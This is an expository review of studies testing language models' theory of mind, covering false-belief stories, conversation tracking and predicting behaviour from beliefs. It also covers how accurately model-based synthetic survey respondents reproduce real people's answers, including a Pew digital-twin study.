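Some benchmark scores from 2025 complicate the idea that reasoning simply makes models more robust. One benchmark is a reworded version of ToMi, the set of computer-generated stories on which GPT-3 and GPT-4 had done poorly. It gives separate scores for questions about characters who are mistaken (false beliefs) and characters who are not (true beliefs). As the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini increased from low to medium to high, the model's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5 to 90.5 to 99.5 percent, but its accuracy on true beliefs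 fell from 65.5 to 38.5 to 28.5 percent. The average stayed at about 64 percent.

This looks more like a growing tendency to assume that characters are mistaken than like better tracking of what they know. A test of only false beliefs would have shown a huge improvement. De Haan and colleagues object that greater effort did not have this effect on o1, a larger OpenAI model, whose true-belief score rose from 37 to 49 percent. That is a fair reply about effort, but even at its best o1 got fewer than half of the true-belief questions right, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 80.5 percent. On false beliefs, GPT-4o got only 38.5 percent. Across both kinds of question, o1 at high effort scored 73 percent and GPT-4o scored 59.5 percent.

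Reasoning also helped less with goals than with beliefs. In a benchmark about a person moving around a home, o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 97 percent on questions about what the person believed, but only 45 percent on questions about what the person was trying to do.

### Older models told to write out steps

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, report much less encouraging results from chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote seven basic false-belief stories and up to ten altered versions of each, using five kinds of alteration from Ullman and five new ones. In one of the new kinds, the character has to infer what a present is from somebody's feelings. Esther shakes a gift box and can tell that it holds either truffles or licorice. Her parents' card says she is sure to like it, and they know that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys,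 so she should expect truffles even though the box contains licorice.

Six openly available assistants from 2023 and 2024 answered each question twice, once with a direct prompt and once with a prompt that required them to first write down what the character believed after every sentence of the story. The next table gives their accuracy on false-belief questions. The scores for altered stories are simple averages over the ten kinds of alteration. Guessing between two answers would give about 50 percent.

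| Model | Unaltered, direct | Altered, direct | Unaltered, with steps | Altered, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 43% | 77% | 40% |
| Vicuna 33B | 27% | 43% | 82% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93% | 43% | 79% | 45% |
| Yi 34B | 43% | 47% | 100% | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 64% |
| DBRX | 79% | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| Average | 67% | 47% | 90% | 48% |

With direct prompts, four models scored 18 to 50 points lower on the altered stories than on the unaltered ones. Vicuna and Yi did not, but only because they had already failed the unaltered ones. Writing out reasoning steps raised the average on unaltered stories from 67 to 90 percent but barely changed it on altered ones, so the gap between the two grew. The gap grew most for Yi, whose score rose from 43 to 100 percent on the unaltered stories and fell slightly on the altered ones.

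The small overall change on altered stories hides gains and losses that roughly cancel out:

| Change to the story | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36% | 61% |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 67% | 79% |
| The question is about another character | 72% | 77% |
| The container is transparent | 39% | 44% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 46% | 50% |
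| The character relies on what usually happens | 51% | 52% |
| The character can't interpret the label | 35% | 27% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 33% | 24% |
| The object changes by itself, like ripening fruit | 56% | 44% |
| The character relies on somebody's feelings | 38% | 26% |

Nickel and colleagues suggest an explanation for the losses. In several of these stories, an early detail, such as the character being unable to read, decides the answer. That detail may lose its influence on the final answer as the model writes down one belief after another. The required format could add to the problem because the model has to commit to a belief after every sentence, even before the story has given the character any reason to hold one.

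The models seemed to use the steps they wrote. Correct steps tended to accompany correct answers, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58, which suggests that wrong answers often came from wrong steps. Mixtral was an exception, because writing out steps improved its answers even when the steps were incorrect.

Most kinds of alteration had only about 8 to 14 false-belief questions per model, so a single answer can shift a score by 7 to 12 percentage points. The average loss for labels the character can't interpret amounts to four answers out of 48. The overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single row, but it comes from only a few stories put to six models. Nickel and colleagues also did not collect human answers for comparison.

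### Why the two results differ

The age of the models probably explains a good deal. The project goes back at least to October 2024, when *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nickel, Schrewe and Flek, 2024) addressed the same question. None of the six assistants in the 2026 paper is a reasoning model, because Nickel and colleagues could not control the form of such models' reasoning. Telling an older model to produce a list in a fixed format is very different from letting a newer model write at any length, go back, and correct itself, as it has been trained to do. Llama 3, the strongest of the six, already behaved more like the newer models. Writing out steps raised its accuracy on six of the ten alterations, including the transparent container (from 43 to 57 percent), and left the other four scores unchanged.

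The scoring differs too. De Haan and colleagues gave half marks for near misses and corrections, while Nickel and colleagues counted only the final answer. Nobody has run the same stories on both groups of models, so we can't say how much each difference matters.

Some of the hardest stories were similar in both papers. Placing the object on a container was among the changes the older assistants handled worst, and most of them had difficulty with transparent containers. The reasoning models failed almost completely on the two stories where the moved object was in plain view. Reasoning seems to have fixed many of the other failures, at least in these few stories, but the models still did not reliably infer what a person knows from what that person can see.

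### Conversations where people come and go

Short stories usually make it fairly clear who knows what, but real conversations rarely do, so a reader has to remember who was there at each point. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for this problem, with about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations that a GPT-3.5 model had written. In one, Linda tells the others about her golden retriever while Kailey is away getting coffee. The model being tested reads the whole conversation, and when asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is, it should answer that she doesn't know.

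Kim and colleagues ask about the same piece of information in several ways, including who knows it, who could answer a question about it, and whether a particular person does. A model that has kept track of who was present should get all of these right. Under the strictest score that allows a comparison with people, one mistake fails the whole set of questions. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, passed 12.3 percent of the sets, while people passed 87.5 percent. Chain-of-thought prompting helped most models but still left them far behind people. A smaller model trained on the benchmark beat people on individual kinds of question but still got far fewer whole sets right.

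In the 2025 scores that de Haan and colleagues reprint, some reasoning models do better here. OpenAI's o1-preview got 44 percent of complete sets right and R1 got 38 percent, compared with 11 percent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini got only 2 percent, even at high effort.

An informal rerun in 2026 tested newer models on 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4 percent of them, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed more than 60 percent. Another language model graded the answers this time, but even allowing for that change, this is a large improvement on GPT-4. The rerun did not compare any model with and without reasoning, so the improvement could also come from better training in general.

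The newer models still scored about 20 points below people. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the human score comes from computer science students who answered only 32 sets in 2023. With so few sets, chance alone could put the true human score anywhere from about 72 to 95 percent. The students also answered fewer kinds of question per set than the models did, because Kim and colleagues considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for people.

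The newer models did better when they could choose between two stated beliefs than when they had to list everyone who knew something, while people did about equally well on both. Sometimes the models failed to notice that someone had been absent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, treated Nathaniel as knowing about a volunteering trip that another speaker had described before he joined the conversation. Other times the models were too cautious, and left people off a list unless the conversation explicitly confirmed that they had taken the information in.

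Not every answer marked wrong was clearly wrong, though. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina arrives, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, which is sensible if he has mistaken her for Elena.

### Stories that are new each time

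A program can avoid the problem of memorized stories by producing new ones for every test. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) describes one such program, ExploreToM, which searches for plots that are difficult for a given model. It uses A*, a search method that extends the most promising partial solutions first. On some of the resulting sets, Llama-3.1 70B got 0 percent right and GPT-4o got 9 percent. Because the program searches for failures, these scores are not typical, but they show that both models still had serious weaknesses that fixed tests could miss.

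The same program can produce training data, and training on it raised scores on established benchmarks by up to 29 points. *Explore Theory of Mind* suggests that ordinary text rarely requires a model to keep track of who knows what, so pretraining may give it little practice. If so, the weakness comes partly from what people write, not only from how much a model can work out before answering. The gains could also be the "training away" that Hu and colleagues warn about.

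There appear to be no published results yet on altered false-belief stories, FANToM or ExploreToM for models released since the middle of 2026.

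## From naming a belief to predicting what a person will do

Someone who simulates a shopper or a voter usually wants to know what that person will do. The person's beliefs matter to the simulation only if the predicted behaviour depends on them. GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's altered stories suggested that the predicted behaviour might not depend on beliefs, and several groups have since tested this link directly.

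### Mary and the moldy chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks models three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The right answers are that she isn't aware, she will pay, and paying was reasonable.

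The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so a model must infer that nobody can see into a closed Pringles can. They cover ten everyday situations in which someone lacks information, such as buying secondhand goods with hidden flaws. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept those that three human annotators all accepted.

They tested 21 models, the newest being the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

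| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
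| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3 percent on the last question, far worse than guessing. It usually judged the action unreasonable, as if Mary had known about the mold. Given its scores, it must also have given inconsistent answers in at least 46 percent of the stories, getting the person's knowledge right and their behaviour wrong.

Reasoning models did better overall, but longer reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. Setting o1's reasoning effort to high raised its score on behaviour only from 58.8 to 60.2 percent.

 

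The person is unaware in every story, so "no" is always the right answer to the question about knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8 percent on knowledge but 22.1 percent on behaviour, which may reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than any understanding of the stories. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the person knows the truth because a model could answer those correctly from the facts alone. But Kosinski's controls had shown that such stories help detect a model that always answers as if the person is unaware.

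The judgement question has a similar weakness, because the correct answer is always "reasonable". A model that tends to call anything involving mold or venomous snakes unreasonable would score badly even if it kept track of what people knew. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and no model scored above 30 percent, but rewording the question would not remove that tendency.

Scores also varied with the situation. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted what characters would do nearly as well as they identified what characters knew, perhaps because safety training makes models more alert to such topics. Three of the large models judged actions somewhat better in stories about misleading containers, which resemble the Smarties task.

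### What prompting repaired

Gu and colleagues then tried to help three of the models. Each cell in the next table shows accuracy on behaviour, followed by accuracy on judgement.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about what the person knows | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
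| Instruction to think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Instruction to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| The more specific instruction and the reminder together | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The general instruction helped much less than the specific one, and one of the stories shows why. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Thinking step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor would mainly be concerned about safety because of the snake, and predicted that the neighbor would keep away and alert animal control. With the specific instruction, GPT-4o noted that the neighbor doesn't know about the snake.

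These models could predict a person's behaviour from what that person didn't know, but they often didn't consider it unless the prompt pointed them to it. The reminder alone barely improved Llama's judgements, which suggests that including the relevant fact in the prompt is not always enough.

When a researcher uses a model to simulate people, the simulated people may act as if they know whatever is in the prompt. If the researcher describes a product's hidden defect and asks how shoppers will respond, the simulated shoppers may avoid the product. A reminder that shoppers don't know about the defect would probably help, but only if the researcher realizes in advance that their ignorance matters.

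Stating a belief in the prompt may not help a weaker model. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) placed GPT-4o-mini in simulated real-life situations where it had to choose an action that fitted what a speaker meant. The prompt stated the characters' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, but the model's choices did not consistently reflect them.

### Fruit in containers and films at a festival

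A language model could answer all of Gu's questions correctly and still rely on separate learned patterns for groceries, toolboxes and phones. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model's answers come from one set of principles. They treat theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, so it should apply in any setting and should support both predicting actions from beliefs and desires and inferring beliefs and desires from actions.

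In their simpler task, ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. In the prompt, Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o the actual contents, what Jason believes each container holds, and which fruit he likes, and asked which container he would open. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of preferences make 243 versions. The researchers recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket".

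They compared these with a rule-based model of human judgement, which weighs what Jason wants and believes against the effort of walking, and with simpler versions that ignore some of those factors. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the full model.

However, it is easy to score well on this task. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the basket contains something he likes and the box doesn't. That is true in 36 of the 243 versions, so a program that always answered "box" would be right 85 percent of the time without using any information about Jason's beliefs or desires. GPT-4o did better than this, since it sometimes correctly predicted that he would walk to the basket.

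The second task, MovieWorld, has the same structure as ContainerWorld, with a counterpart for every version. The character is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Each is action, romance or both. In ContainerWorld, if Jason likes only apples and thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, he should cross the room. In the matching version of MovieWorld, if he likes only romance and thinks the first film is action and the second is romance, he should wait.

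GPT-4o still agreed best with the full model of human judgement, but less closely than before. Its predictions in the two tasks correlated at only 0.48, when applying a single theory to both should give a figure close to 1. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, its answers about beliefs matched fairly well between the tasks (0.78), but its answers about desires hardly matched (0.18).

A matched pair of tasks like this can reveal more than a benchmark average. A high average may come from habits that happen to suit most of the stories, like always choosing the box, but a habit tied to boxes and baskets has no obvious use in a task set at a film festival. The comparison also needs no human answer key. A model with a strange but unified theory of how people behave would give matching answers in both settings, even if they counted as wrong on a human-based test.

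The two tasks are not perfectly equivalent, though. Jason can take an apple from a box that contains both fruits, but someone who dislikes action films can't watch only the romantic half of an action-romance. Waiting 85 minutes longer for a film may also seem a much greater burden than walking 50 steps. A sensible person might therefore give different answers to the two questions in some pairs, and Muchovej and colleagues collected no human answers that would show how often.

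Their last study avoids this problem by staying within one setting at a time. Muchovej and colleagues had GPT-4o infer a character's beliefs or desires from an action, then checked whether it would predict the same action from those beliefs or desires. Suppose someone goes to the later film expecting a romance, and GPT-4o infers that this person likes action films. That inference would be odd, but it would pass the check if GPT-4o also predicted that an action fan who expected a romance would choose the later film. Even on this lenient check, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect consistency they expected of a theory, with both the fruit and the films.

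Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other models to behave similarly.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

In conversations and games, people also have to adjust to each other. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) call predicting what a partner will do "literal theory of mind" and adapting to it "functional theory of mind". They argue that existing benchmarks measure only the literal kind, and that we shouldn't assume a model will act on its own predictions as a person would. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difference the "knowing-doing gap".

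Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. Against an opponent that always plays rock, a player should soon notice and keep playing paper. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measure how well a player adapts by its regret:

regret per round = average of (points for the best reply − points actually won)

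A perfect player has a regret of 0, and a player that chooses at random has an expected regret of 1. They separately asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated the regret it would have had by acting on those predictions. For comparison, they used a simple learning program that starts with no knowledge of the game.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
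|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

In rock, paper, scissors, the Llama 2 base model predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played little better than chance. Choosing each move equally often is the game-theoretic solution, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues argue that this is a poor defence of the model's play when the opponent has played rock dozens of times in a row.

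The base model's behavior may have a less puzzling explanation. When it picks its own move, it is continuing the record of a game by predicting what the player in that record would do next. If that player has ignored the opponent's pattern for thirty rounds, the most realistic continuation may be to keep ignoring it. Riemer and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it fits the two assistants less well.

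Some later models did better. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.44 when it simply answered questions about its next move, and 0.21 when it reasoned step by step. When Riemer and colleagues told it the opponent's next move, leaving it nothing to predict, its regret was still 0.24. Adding an instruction to maximize its points lowered this to 0.15. In a game where the players gain by coordinating, Llama 3's regret was 1.34 even when it knew its partner's next move, compared with 0.21 for the learning program. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of this to difficulty reasoning over a long record of past rounds, which is not specifically a problem with understanding other players.

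A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Against opponents that never changed their move, its regret was only 0.07, slightly lower than the learning program's, although it correctly predicted just 63.7 percent of their moves. Against tit-for-tat partners, which responded to its moves, its regret was 0.91. A model can therefore be good at either predicting or adapting without being good at the other.

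These experiments bear on simulation less directly than Gu's do, because the models were playing as themselves rather than as a particular person. Real people don't always find the best reply, so low regret would not prove that a model plays like them. But a simulation of a negotiation or a market needs characters who respond to one another, and a model that predicts the other side well may still write a character who doesn't act on that prediction.

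### False beliefs in the first and third person

Even when a belief is stated outright, a model's answer may depend on whose belief it is. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) used a simple test of this in *Belief in the Machine*. For example, a user might say they believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, then ask whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false. On such false beliefs, 15 models averaged 54.4 percent accuracy when the belief was the user's own and 80.7 percent when it belonged to a third person, such as Mary.

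The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards acknowledged 62.6 percent of false beliefs stated in the first person and 95 percent of those stated in the third. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs was 98.2 percent when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy was over 90 percent for true beliefs and 14.4 percent for false ones.

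These models can evidently handle the idea that someone is wrong. R1 also had the best score in Gu's study for judging the actions of people who didn't know something. According to Nature Asia's press release on the belief study (2025), the models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief. That looks more like an assistant's habit of correcting mistakes, plausibly from later training, than a failure to understand the question. A person asked the same odd question might also respond to the false claim first.

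The third-person result is more encouraging for simulation, because researchers often describe the person to the model in the third person. But neither kind of question tests whether a model can play the mistaken person.

### How consistent people are

One could reply that people don't apply their understanding of others consistently either. Psychologists distinguish between inferring what someone else can see or believes, remembering it, and using it. Gu and colleagues cite Ian Apperly's work on a laboratory task in which participants follow instructions from a "director" who can't see some of the objects. Adults make many errors in this task, although they could presumably say which objects the director can't see. Surveys have also shown that people's actual choices don't always match their stated opinions.

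*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 openly available models on a false-belief task and found that both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". A model that gave the same answer to both wordings would be a slightly worse simulation of people because it would be more consistent than they are.

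The studies include little human data for judging how much inconsistency is normal. Gu and colleagues collected human answers to 150 questions about 50 of their stories. People did well on all three kinds of question, and their accuracy dropped much less than the models' did from questions about knowledge to those about behaviour and judgement. This is evidence against the idea that the models were just reproducing a human weakness. However, the selection of stories favours people. The annotators had to agree on what an unaware person would do, and about two thirds of the candidate stories failed the checks, so the remaining stories are the ones people find easiest to answer consistently.

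Riemer and colleagues compared the models with a learning program and assumed, without testing people, that humans would be consistent. Most adults could probably beat an opponent who plays rock a hundred times, so the missing human data matters little for that game, but it matters more for the others. Muchovej and colleagues used a rule-based model of human judgement and expected near-perfect consistency from anything with a theory of mind. People might well fall short of that, especially when they have to infer desires from a single action. Giving the fruit and film questions to the same group of people would show how GPT-4o's inconsistency compares with theirs.

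## How well models reproduce the answers of real people

Few of the theory-of-mind studies gave models and people the same questions. Survey researchers routinely do, because polling organizations and universities already have answers from thousands of people. A synthetic respondent is a model prompted to answer as a described person would. It is called a digital twin if the description comes from one real person's data and the researcher compares the model's answers with that person's.

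Some researchers report that models predict people's survey answers almost as accurately as those people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey, while others report that models barely do better than guessing. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured accuracy.

### Three kinds of match and a baseline

Pollsters mostly care about percentages. If 40 percent of real people and 52 percent of synthetic respondents agree with a statement, the error is 12 percentage points. Averaging such errors over many answers and questions gives the average absolute error of a survey.

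To compare the full spread of answers, researchers often use the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |share of people who chose an option − share predicted for it|

Researchers compare simulated and real answers by calculating the share of respondents who would have to switch answers for the two distributions to match. For answers on a scale, they also compare standard deviations. If the simulated answers have a smaller standard deviation than the real ones, the simulated people are too much alike.

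*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of how well a model matches individual people. Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the predicted and real answers, with that distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. The correlation between predicted and real answers, calculated across people for each question, shows whether the model predicts higher answers for people who gave higher answers.

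Suppose that five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and three simulators try to predict their answers:

| | Real answer | Average for everyone | Right spread, wrong people | Right order, one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Cho | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Eva | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Accuracy | | 87% | 87% | 83% |
| Correlation | | none | 0 | 1 |

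The simulator that gives everyone the average answer is 87 percent accurate, even though it uses no information specific to Ana or Eva. It scores higher than the simulator that puts all five people in the right order. An accuracy figure therefore means little until we know what the average answer would have scored on the same questions.

A correlation calculated across questions instead of across people can also mislead. Some questions get high answers from nearly everyone and others get low ones, so the average answer to each question correlates fairly well with any one person's answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 papers that used simulated respondents. By its criteria, 35 papers checked only averages, 11 also checked the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those 6 reported a comparison with the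 average answer.

People also contradict themselves when they take the same survey twice, so it isn't reasonable to expect a model to match their answers perfectly. The best studies ask participants the same questions again a few weeks later and use their consistency as the upper benchmark for the model.

### The first encouraging results

Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in a US election survey and reported that these "silicon samples" reproduced the distributions of opinion in many subgroups. Ahn and colleagues later rescored the released predictions for four attitude questions. They found that GPT-3's answers varied 99 percent as much as people's, compared with 49 to 63 percent for newer models in three other datasets. But predicting the average answer for everyone was slightly more accurate than using GPT-3's individual predictions (76.6 versus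 75.3 percent). Argyle's result is therefore better evidence that GPT-3 can simulate populations than that it can predict individuals' answers.

The best-known claim about simulating individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, they built simulations of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. In the first version of the paper, which had a different title, they reported that the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

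The score of 85 percent should also be compared with a baseline. In the current version, people repeated 79.5 percent of their answers, and giving everyone the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time. Dividing the second number by the first gives this baseline a score of 75 percent. A score of 85 is still a real improvement, but covers only about two fifths of the distance from 75 to 100.

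### Twenty datasets on one scale

Early studies each used their own survey, model and measure, which made them hard to compare. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, put 20 datasets into a single multiple-choice format, with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles and moral dilemmas. The model's task is to predict how a whole group's answers divide among the options, not to play one respondent. The score is

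score = 100 × (1 − distance from the human answers ÷ distance of an even split from the human answers)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and dividing the answers evenly among the options scores 0. (In practice the denominator is an average over each dataset.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. If 70 percent of people would divert a runaway train in a moral dilemma, guessing an even split would be off by 20 points, and a model with a score of 41 would be off by about 12. Predictions this accurate provide useful information about people but are far from a replacement for asking them.

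The models did best on stated opinions and self-descriptions, as in large surveys of Americans and Africans. They did worse at predicting choices, such as which gamble people would take or whom they would save in an accident. This resembles the gap between naming a belief and predicting behaviour in Gu's stories, although most of these choices were hypothetical too. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, and on ratings of jokes, even the best models were often less accurate than a guess that people would split evenly among the possible answers.

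Hu, Baumann and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people largely agreed, the post-trained versions scored up to 40 points higher. Their advantage shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the base models scored higher. Overall, post-training helped the larger models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after.

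As with other comparisons of base and post-trained models, part of the difference may come from how the researchers got the answers. They read the base models' probabilities for each answer option directly, but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because they had found that post-trained models do much better this way.

### A synthetic copy of a national poll

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, published one of the most detailed comparisons so far, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). Pew had surveyed its panel of randomly selected Americans in January, March and April that year. It then gave the same surveys to digital twins of 6,700 participants from the first survey, 3,398 from the second and 4,981 from the third.

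Pew Research Center gave each twin a profile of the person it simulated, including age, sex, race, party, ideology, religious attendance, county, votes in 2022 and 2024, and 71 answers from a 2025 survey about politics and values. GPT-5.1 added a short commentary, written as a social scientist might, on what the answers implied. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt to help it stay consistent.

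The results were off by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was about 11 points in January and April and 15 in March, when the survey dealt with world affairs and included knowledge questions. By Pew Research Center's figures, some groups fared worse than others:

| Group | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 16.1 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
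| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| People with at most a high school education | 13.6 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |
| All adults | 12.4 |

The twins also did especially poorly for people who rarely or never use the internet. Real percentages for small groups are less certain, which raises the measured error for those groups a little, but this can't explain the error for Republicans, who make up a large part of the sample. The errors for both parties are larger than the error for all adults, so some of them must cancel out in the national figures.

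The worst errors came when nearly all the synthetic respondents gave the same answer. According to Pew Research Center, 98 percent of them thought that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries. Only 42 percent of Americans thought so, while 24 percent said that both benefit equally and 19 percent weren't sure. On 47 percent of the questions, the synthetic respondents left at least one available answer unchosen, which never happened with the human respondents. No synthetic respondent reported sleeping ten hours or more, or four hours or less.

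The twins' answers were close to the public's on some questions. In Opus's simulation, 62 percent of twins wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, compared with 60 percent of Americans. Opus was also within a point on the shares who were dissatisfied with the country's direction (70 percent, against 69) and who felt that their political side was mostly losing (63 percent in both). Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the January questions on which a model's average error was 5 points or less, on topics ranging from having a retirement account to worrying about housing costs. But even when a combined total is accurate, the individual answers that make it up can be wrong. None of Opus's twins wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, a view that 11 percent of Americans hold.

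Pew Research Center also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1, whose average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus. Pew found that the two models did well on almost entirely different questions, and neither was consistently better on any topic. GPT-5.1 estimated that 100 percent of Americans were dissatisfied with the country. But its estimate of the share who see clear solutions to most big national problems was 57 percent, close to the real 56, while Opus estimated 25. GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle. Seventy-four percent of real Republicans viewed Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favourably. Opus estimated 85 percent, while GPT-5.1 estimated that 63 percent of Republicans viewed him unfavourably.

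Opinions also change after a model's training data ends. In *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions*, a chapter of the same report, Pew Research Center (2026) tracks approval of President Trump, which fell from 37 percent in January to 34 percent in April. The synthetic figure was 46 percent both times. Reusing Pew's figure from the previous October, 40 percent, would have produced errors of 3 and 6 points instead of 9 and 12. The synthetic figures were close for Democrats, whose views had barely changed, but were off by up to 19 points for Republicans, whose approval had dropped.

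These results apply to twins, which are one way of using a model. Pew Research Center acknowledges that asking a model for percentages directly usually gives more accurate totals, but it chose twins because they show where a simulation fails and allow the same breakdowns by group as a real survey.

### Differences between groups

Many people who buy synthetic surveys want to compare groups, for example to decide which customers to target. In Pew's study, the synthetic twins of real respondents often exaggerated what set a group apart. Ninety-seven percent of the Hispanic twins said they were likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 42 percent of real Hispanic respondents. Among Democrats, 86 percent of the twins said the existence of billionaires was bad for the country, compared with 45 percent of the people they represented.

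Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much four models exaggerate the link between people's traits and their answers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models only demographic descriptions and used questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries for the latter. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political leaning explains. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67 percent in the simulated answers.

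Group membership can explain a large share of the variation in a model's answers either because answers within each group vary too little or because the gaps between groups are too large. Suppose that two equally large groups have average answers of 3.8 and 4.2, and that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains about 4 percent of the variation. If a model keeps both averages but shrinks the standard deviation within the groups to 0.2, membership explains 50 percent. Pew's results suggest that this loss of variety is common. But Chen and colleagues also found that the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. In at least half of the cases, a team relying on the models would have targeted the wrong group.

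They also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The models at best matched the table's accuracy on the US questions, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the international ones. However, they reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well.

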